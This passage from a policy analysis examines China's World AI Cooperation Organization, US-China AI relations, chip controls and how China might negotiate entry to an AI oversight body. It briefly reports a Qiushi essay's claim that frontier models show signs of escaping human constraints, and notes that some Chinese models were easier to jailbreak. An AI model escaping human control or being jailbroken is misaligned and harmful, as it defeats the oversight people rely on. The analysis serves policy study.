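Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed soon afterwards, on 31 July, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, adds Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, for a total of 37. By November the foreign ministry put the total at 38.

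Of the 37 governments on SESEC's list, 16 are ones it classes as Asian (including Russia), 13 are African, 5 are from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 are European (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The list includes no member of the G7 or the European Union. It also omits India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which all have large AI ambitions, and Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

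Many of the signatories were already close to Beijing. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration on AI by the leaders of that organisation, a security and economic grouping of China, Russia and their neighbours. The declaration names nine countries, all of which have signed the WAICO agreement. It does not name India, which is also a member of the grouping.

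However, signing did not mean choosing a side. Kenya was a founding member of the network of safety institutes. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which is now run through the OECD and which SESEC treats as the nearest Western equivalent.

On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement. Xinhua reported three days later that China was the first country to ratify and that the foreign ministry hoped more would join. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it.

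### The rules of WAICO

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects its chair each year, taking fair geographical balance into account, and may create other bodies.

Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications. Article 10 sets no criteria, so a government need not change its laws, open its laboratories or negotiate with each existing member. This differs sharply from the WTO's entry process. According to SESEC, the Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. These rules provide only for states and organisations of states, so Taiwan cannot take part as a customs territory, as it does in the WTO.

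The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it fails after exhausting every effort, it can vote:

1. At least two-thirds of all members must attend the meeting.
2. A decision then needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

This means that the number of votes required depends on how many members there are and how many turn up:

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes to pass if only that many attend and vote | Votes to pass if everyone votes |
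|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower minimums of 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three, but two-thirds of 20 is just over 13 and two-thirds of 2 is more than 1. One vote could be enough in a three-member WAICO only if the other member present abstained. His broader worry is reasonable, because an organisation that can start with three members could for a while be little more than an arrangement between China and two partners.

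These rules give China no veto. If all 38 members voted, China would need 12 others to block a decision. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, by contrast, it holds more than a quarter of the votes. China's influence in WAICO will have to come from hosting it, paying for it and supplying the technology that many members want. These advantages could easily matter more than the voting rule, especially if members settle most questions by consensus and few want to oppose the host.

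Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. That scale has ten classes and a separate one for the least developed members. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. WAICO can accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. It may also earn revenue from projects.

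A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but still has to pay what it owes.

WAICO's purposes include addressing AI risks together and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Its functions, set out in Article 3, are mostly about cooperation. Members are to match AI suppliers with countries that need AI, train people, coordinate strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. None of these functions would let WAICO test a company's model, inspect a data centre or penalise a member. Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI.

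Magliveras suggests that WAICO might nevertheless produce binding rules, perhaps as principles and guidelines, which could then influence the UN. This is possible, but the functions he lists are coordinating rules and building consensus, which fall well short of a power to bind members against their will.

### Outside the UN, but supporting it

WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes. Its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI. In 2025, Chinese officials described the UN as the main channel for governing AI and WAICO as a useful supplement, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

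Beijing has not fully explained why it built WAICO outside the UN when it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. To set up a new UN agency, China would have had to negotiate its powers and location with every member, including the United States, which was by then voting against even a scientific panel. Outside the UN, China could propose the headquarters, invite whoever was interested and have a signed agreement within a year. Guterres's presence at the ceremony still gave WAICO some of the UN's legitimacy.

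### What WAICO is for

Chinese accounts emphasize developing countries. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in November 2026 that AI governance lagged behind the technology, was badly fragmented and seriously under-represented developing countries. The foreign ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and training for the global South.

At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. The training offer is modest. If all the places went to the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year.

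Some members want much more. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office and said AI governance should cover everything from semiconductors to ethics. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, stresses common technical standards and compatible systems. Both are useful to a country that buys its technology from abroad, though common standards could also tie it more closely to Chinese suppliers.

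Critics disagree about what WAICO will do. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 describes WAICO as part of a strategy of building parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. He expects it to make state control of information look normal, because officials who train together and share standards gradually come to share ideas of good practice. He also notes that China prefers forums where governments decide to those where companies and campaigners take part.

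Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that rule-making is the right place to start. She sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. It may help China find partners, gather steady support for its positions at the UN and spread its AI systems abroad. Using those systems could then lead countries to adopt norms that no one had negotiated.

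So far, Blablová's account fits the evidence better, since the quantified promises are about training and equipment. Caster's concern is about the longer term, and nobody can test it until WAICO has a budget and staff and has made some decisions.

Blablová also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. She suggests WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing of the models its members adopt.

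### What China asks for

China has made roughly the same four demands since Xi's initiative of October 2023. It wants every country to have an equal right to develop AI and take part in governing it, whatever its size or political system. It also wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, developing countries to get access to the technology and help in using it, and governments to stop using export controls and "exclusive groups" to hold others back.

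The first two demands suit China because it is outside the G7 process and the network of institutes but is usually in the majority in the General Assembly. But many other governments want the same things for their own reasons. A country with no AI industry has little chance of influencing the Hiroshima code, while at the UN it can at least speak and vote.

China can offer wider access to AI. Its companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. In Shanghai, Guterres praised this as valuable for the world and also called for affordable computing power. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, sees a commercial strategy in which China hopes to make its models the world's default and undercut American companies that charge for closed ones, although giving the weights away also makes it hard for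 Chinese companies to profit.

The demand about export controls affects China most directly. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's argument that Washington is combining these controls with small, closed groups of allies to preserve its dominance. Beijing had made a very similar argument about the nuclear and missile supplier groups. The argument is again somewhat selective, since China also restricts exports, including rare earths.

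The same institute lists six subjects on which it thinks the two countries could still cooperate, including lethal autonomous weapons, cross-border crime, research on climate and health, and models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute does not speak for the government, but its list suggests that Chinese analysts can defend WAICO and still see room for a deal with Washington on the most dangerous systems.

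### Loss of control

Official Chinese texts have mentioned human control of AI for several years. Xi's 2023 initiative calls for AI to always remain under human control, and the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed a few weeks later, refers to problems controlling the most capable models. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published the second version of a national AI safety framework, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

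The language became much stronger in November 2026, when *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

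Party officials read Qiushi for guidance on what the leadership thinks, but an essay there is not a law or a negotiating position. Policy moved somewhat the same month, when China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

These warnings are hard to reconcile with China's promotion of open weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards if the model turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public. If Beijing believes what Qiushi published, it will eventually have to decide which models are too capable to release. WAICO's agreement, which encourages open-source development, does not help with that decision.

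### Relations with the United States in December 2026

France announced the latest attempt at an agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Its signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither China nor the United States signed. According to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

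Two weeks later, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). President Donald Trump had just told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). China is more comfortable than the United States with the idea of a UN framework, but it has not said publicly what inspection or testing of its own companies it would accept under one.

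The United States and China are also arguing about how Chinese companies train their models. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as TNW reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

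Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI companies. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, limits on chips leave a large loophole, because a company can train its own model on an American model's outputs without owning the hardware that trained the American model.

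The chip controls have changed several times. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, but not its newest chips. Blablová thinks such changes help Beijing. She also cites short-lived American licensing rules for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and argues that China can look like the steadier partner to a government choosing between it and the United States.

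The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI directly, though not often. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to start official talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no way to verify compliance, but it dealt with a military question that both WAICO and the UN panel leave out.

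In July 2026, TNW reported that the Chinese and American governments were preparing their first official AI talks under Trump. Distillation came up when officials from the two countries met that month, and Reuters reported that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique.

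## How China might bargain over an AI body founded by the United States and its allies

The United States and its allies have not founded an AI agency that China could apply to join. Any account of how China would bargain over one is an inference from its entry into other institutions and from published plans by researchers and companies.

The closest thing to a founding group is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Seven governments signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington. Members promise to depend less on China, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). In November 2026 the United States and some other members signed a second declaration, on protecting AI technology and infrastructure (Pajhwok Afghan News, *US, nine allies sign pact to secure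 AI supply chains*, 2026). Its signatories will set up working groups, according to 박 (2026), *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*.

Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that critics call the initiative non-binding and unfocused. Pax Silica's membership suggests which governments might found an AI agency, but the initiative is not one itself.

### Published proposals

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its own chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and delay its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the economic benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would be better off accepting the same bargain, giving up competition with the democracies in return for the benefits.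 That is the condition for joining, as the essay mentions no agency and no seat for a latecomer.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, sets out a detailed plan, which Forethought describes as work in progress and expects to be wrong in many of its specifics. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found an organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They would then invite all other countries, including China, to join. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

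To join, a country buys a share of the organisation and agrees not to train any AI model above a set size without permission. In return it gets a share of the profits, votes in proportion to its investment, and the right to buy advanced chips. A country that stays out but respects the size limit is "in good standing", so it gets some of the profits and can pay to use the models. Members would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

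Forethought took the idea from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and that all later members together could never hold more than 17 per cent. The other founders accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent.

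China joined Intelsat after that renegotiation, so it was never bound by the terms that most favoured the United States. *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, dates China's declaration as a party to 16 August 1977. China declared that the "Chiang clique" had usurped its name and that Taipei's earlier signatures were void. It later made a similar argument at the atomic energy agency.

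By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give China a leading role from the start in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI, and would be the first two members of the council in charge. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

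### A founding seat

As a founder, China could propose text and block it, as it could in the test-ban talks. It would probably demand equal rank with the United States. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. China delayed the test ban until it had finished its planned tests, and in AI talks it would probably ask for time or chips to narrow the gap before any limit took effect.

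China could offer a great deal in return, including limits on its own developers and access for inspectors to its large data centres. The founders would have to accept the same limits on American companies. They would also have to accept that China could delay agreement on the text, and that some clauses would be weaker as a result.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. But it would let people keep using existing models, so the country with better models when the limits began would keep that advantage. I expect this would be one of the hardest points in the talks.

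### Late entry with a place on the board

An AI body could reserve board seats for the most technically advanced states, as the IAEA does. Mayhew records that an early American draft for the IAEA, from 1955, set aside five board seats for the "most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material". Such a rule names no countries, so a latecomer can qualify without an amendment.

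China would probably demand a board seat that did not depend on an election, and enough votes to influence decisions. It could make the same concessions it made to the IAEA, accepting the ordinary duties of a member and inspections at civilian sites it chose. The founders would need to write the rule for seats before China applied, or be ready to enlarge the board quickly, as the IAEA's members were in 1984.

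Under Forethought's plan, China could get a seat on the board but not enough votes to block the founders. Any country with more than 1 per cent of the investment sits on the board. The United States holds 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes to all countries in good standing, and newcomers can buy the last 23 per cent. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Even if China bought the whole 23 per cent and every country sharing the 10 per cent voted with it, they would have 33 per cent, just short of the third needed to block a decision.

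China's votes could still be useful to Washington. Together the two countries could hold up to 75 per cent of the votes, enough to pass a major decision even if every other founder objected. Forethought's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but its draft treaty omits that condition. America's allies would presumably want the treaty to include it.

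China's votes in the IMF already lag behind its economy, so it is unlikely to accept a permanent cap on its votes in an AI body. A promise to renegotiate by a fixed date, as at Intelsat, might be enough to persuade it to join. The IAEA is a limited precedent because membership obliged China to do very little. Founders who wanted to restrict which AI models Chinese companies could train would be asking for much more in exchange for the same kind of seat.

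### Entry on individually negotiated terms

The founders could instead leave the entry terms open and bargain over them when China applied, as WTO members did. Among the founders, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could each hold out for their own demands, because each controls part of the chip supply chain.

The United States and its allies might ask China to report its largest training runs, stop its companies from copying American models through distillation, and keep the most dangerous models from public release. They might also want special rules for state-funded companies. China would probably demand a lasting right to buy chips, an end date for any rule that applied only to China, and a neutral body to decide whether it had broken one. Its experience with anti-dumping duties gives it good reason to insist on a neutral body.

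For this to work, the founders would have to offer something as valuable as secure market access was in 2001. Advanced chips might be valuable enough. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter chip controls, reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies name the shortage of computing power as a main constraint. Like the economic reformers in the trade talks, these companies could favour foreign commitments because they wanted what came with them. China's own chipmakers would have the opposite interest, because imports would take their customers. In 1999, Beijing protected its telecommunications companies, which were in a similar position.

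The WTO record should also make founders cautious about what they ask for. A limit on the number of chips in a building would be fairly easy to check, as a tariff cut is, but a promise that the state will not influence an AI company would be as hard to enforce as the WTO clause on state enterprises.

### Following the rules from outside

Forethought's category of countries in good standing would let China follow the rules without joining, as it does with the missile group. China would keep its training runs below the limit, let others verify this, and not attack members' computer systems. In return, the founders would give it paid access to their models, some of the profits and a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty, but not a vote or the right to buy advanced chips.

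China would probably ask for the chips anyway. It made most of its missile promises to get American sanctions lifted, and it would have little reason to follow another group's rules while it was still denied chips, the main penalty. It would also want to know who decided whether it was in good standing. Under Forethought's plan, the members decide by a two-thirds vote, which the founders could win on their own.

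The Soviet Union had a comparable arrangement with Intelsat. It launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but that remained small. *Soviet Space Cooperation* reports that the Soviet Union used Intelsat and sent observers to its meetings but owned no share of it. By the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union was considering full membership.

Two governments can also adopt similar rules without an agency. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it describes as modest and pragmatic.

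This path is the easiest to start, because nobody has to agree on votes or seats. But China would probably read its promises literally, as it did when it left missile parts out of its 1992 pledge. An AI promise could fail in the same way if it limited the size of a training run without defining which work counted as part of one. A developer could then split the work into smaller runs and count each separately.

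### A threshold with a date

The founders could reserve permanent board seats for countries whose companies had trained a sufficiently large model before a certain date. This would work like the 1967 cutoff in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which put China among the recognized nuclear-weapon states.

Whether China qualified for a seat would depend on how large a training run the founders required, measured in arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They would prohibit new training above 10²⁴, and a seat rule with that threshold would admit China for DeepSeek-R1 alone. Forethought would require permission only above 10²⁷, 250 times as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 took. If the founders used that figure for seats and chose an early qualifying date, China might not qualify.

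China would therefore probably prefer a test of what models can do. Its companies are closer to the American ones in ability than in computing power. Anthropic puts the American lead in ability at several months or more, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The founders might object that Chinese models owe part of their ability to distillation of American ones.

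The cutoff date matters in a similar way. If it falls a year after an American model reaches some level of ability, China would get in if a Chinese company reached that level six months after the American one, but not if the gap grew to eighteen months. The founders would do better to choose a date in the past, since a future one would give every government a reason to rush its developers to reach that level in time.

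Beijing would also check which other countries qualified for membership. It kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 and wanted India bound by the nuclear test ban treaty. India has signed the November 2026 declaration, so the founders might want a membership rule that gave India a seat.

### The vote to inspect a data centre

China could repeat the calculation behind its 30 votes in the test-ban talks, and look for the lowest number at which the founders could not be sure of getting an inspection. Take a board of 15 countries with one vote each, nine of them Forethought's founders:

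| Rule | Votes needed to inspect | Votes needed to block | Could the nine founders order an inspection alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| Three-fifths | 9 | 7 | Only if all nine agreed |
| Two-thirds | 10 | 6 | No, they would need one more vote |
| Three-quarters | 12 | 4 | No, they would need three more votes |

China would probably insist that an inspection need at least ten votes to go ahead. It might ask for twelve, because with a threshold of ten it could block an inspection only if all five of the other non-founders also withheld their support. The founders' natural opening position is eight votes, or a rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

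Votes weighted by investment would suit China even less. Forethought counts enforcement as a major decision, and the founders' 67 per cent of the vote is enough to approve it.

### Foreign intelligence

The agency would need to know where the data centres were before it could inspect them. Scher and colleagues would let intelligence agencies help find them, using data on chip sales and electricity consumption, informers and any other sources. China might accept this in exchange for a higher voting threshold, as it did in 1996.

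China has less to fear from foreign satellites now that it has many of its own, which it could use to watch American sites. But it could not easily match the records American companies keep of who uses their models, and those records would be the main evidence in any dispute about distillation. China would probably want the agency's own staff to check them before anyone could use them to demand an inspection.

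Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. The founders could ask the host governments for access to those data centres without asking Beijing. Access would give them some information about Chinese training even if China stayed out of the body, at least until the companies moved the work home.

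### Relief from chip controls

Access to chips would probably be China's main demand on every path. Relaxing export controls is the founders' best inducement, but the controls also help maintain the lead that many of them want to keep. Anthropic cites a study estimating that with stricter controls the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector, an advantage that each large chip sale would reduce.

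The founders could release chips in stages as China met each commitment. They could not take back delivered chips, but they could withhold the next generation, which would soon be worth more. They could keep renewing this threat, as the United States once did through its annual review of China's tariff treatment.

China would have to believe that the chips would arrive. Congress obstructed both the nuclear technology and the satellite licences that earlier presidents had offered, and it could do the same with chips.

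The inducement also loses value if China can get chips on easier terms. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*, a critique of American technology policy, accuses the Trump administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". If Beijing can get chips in exchange for money or minerals, it does not need to accept inspections.

### Taiwan

Taiwan would be much more important to an AI body than it was to the UN or the WTO. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agency that tracked chips would need the company's records. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* concludes that the United States could not secure its AI supply chain without Taiwan's cooperation.

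Beijing would almost certainly refuse to join if Taiwan were a founding state. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group for this reason, and its draft treaty invites Taiwan to join later as "Chinese Taipei". Pax Silica has made a similar compromise, in which Taiwan attends as a participant but, according to Focus Taiwan, has not signed the declaration.

The founders could admit Taiwan as something other than a state, as the WTO did, or settle for a non-governmental arrangement like the IAEA's. Under Forethought's plan, very large companies could also buy shares without voting rights, so TSMC might take part while Taiwan's government stayed outside.

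Taiwan would have more reason to object than it did in those cases, because it would be opening its most valuable industry to an agency in which China might hold a seat. It could refuse to share its records until it got a better status. The order of entry would matter too, as it did in trade. If the founding group admitted Taiwan early, China might refuse to join.

### How far the record applies

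China has better alternatives now than when it negotiated over trade, because it has AI companies near the frontier and its own organisation, WAICO. The companies matter more, since WAICO has no leading chips to distribute and an agreement to limit AI would mean little if Chinese companies ignored it. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Other governments therefore need China's participation, much as they did in the test-ban talks, and China would probably hold out for substantial concessions.

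Some of the pressures that once moved Beijing are weaker on AI. China was alone in testing nuclear weapons in 1996, but the United States is at least as reluctant as China to accept international rules on AI. There is also no clear evidence that a group in the Chinese leadership wants foreign rules on AI to help it win arguments at home, as Zhu Rongji wanted foreign rules on trade.

Chinese officials may also draw a different lesson from the Cold War than Americans do. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a Townhall columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart how long the Americans and Soviets had taken to build nuclear cooperation. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark by an unnamed person is weak evidence, but others in Beijing could easily think the same.

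AI is also developing too fast for a negotiation as long as the one over trade. Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy by 2028, while fifteen-year talks that began in 2027 would end in 2042. The test-ban and nuclear-supplier talks were much shorter, partly because nobody drew up long lists of special terms for China. Quick talks over an AI body would have to avoid such lists too.

The organisation would also need rules it could change, because developers keep learning to build more capable models with less computing. Forethought proposes letting the organisation adjust its threshold. As with the missile guidelines, Beijing would probably ask that no change bind it without its consent. That could leave the founders with an outdated threshold within a year or two.

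The analogy is weakest for inspection. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground there, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state wait up to 120 hours before admitting inspectors. An operator could stop a training run and delete the records long before that.

Computer hardware is easier to check than software. A United Nations paper (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. Scher and colleagues propose keeping every group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. This limit is low enough that it would bring inspectors into many ordinary businesses.

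AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for better technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading AI companies and read their internal messages and work logs. Such inspections might well catch a secret project, but they go far beyond anything China has accepted. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either.

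Some Chinese researchers are looking for less intrusive methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University, Dong calls for independent checks that do not expose trade secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Dong also thinks arms-control inspections offer only limited guidance for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss checks that rely on human oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. They say these methods are at different stages of development and need more testing. If the methods improve, China could agree to more inspection while revealing less.

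### Whether to begin without China

The simplest reason to begin without China is that a smaller group can agree faster. Washington deliberately kept the group that founded Intelsat small, and its members reached their first agreement two years after Congress authorised the project. But Intelsat could provide a useful service to its members whatever the Soviet Union did. A body meant to limit dangerous AI cannot do its main job while a leading developer remains outside.

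Anthropic argues instead that the United States will get further with China on safety if it first builds a lead of one to two years. Bargaining theory offers some support, since a country with worse alternatives will concede more to join. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, though that does not refute its argument. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. A country that expects to be shut out also has a strong reason to race. Goldstein and Salib accept the need for pressure, but they would have Washington threaten trade restrictions only to obtain limits that bind both sides.

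Beijing's bargaining position grew stronger while the United States kept it out of the UN, which suggests that delaying China's admission to an AI body could weaken the founders' position. Delay would help them only if their lead over China grew in the meantime.

Forethought leaves China out on the grounds that Washington would not accept China as a founder. That is probably right for now, but the two governments have begun to talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an official dialogue on AI as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. The Center for American Progress, a research group close to the Democrats, urged both sides to discuss the pace of AI development at the talks planned for September, although it did not expect a treaty.

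The strongest reason to include China from the start is that the rules would then apply to the leading AI companies, including Chinese ones. But China could also help write terms that stall the body. It helped write the entry-into-force condition that still keeps the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from taking effect.

Supporters of early inclusion can also argue that China is better at keeping rules it helped write. The evidence is mixed. China had no part in drafting either the missile guidelines or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it took the treaty more seriously, perhaps because the treaty gave it a high rank.

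The founders could also write a draft without China, then bring China in before anyone signed. The United States did something like this with the Soviet Union when it designed the IAEA. Mayhew describes how the United States began a draft with seven other countries, sent it to the Soviet Union in July 1955, and then circulated it to 84 governments, 40 of which sent comments. The following year, a group of twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, revised the text. The United States kept the advantage of writing the first version, and the Soviet Union could object while the text was still easy to change.
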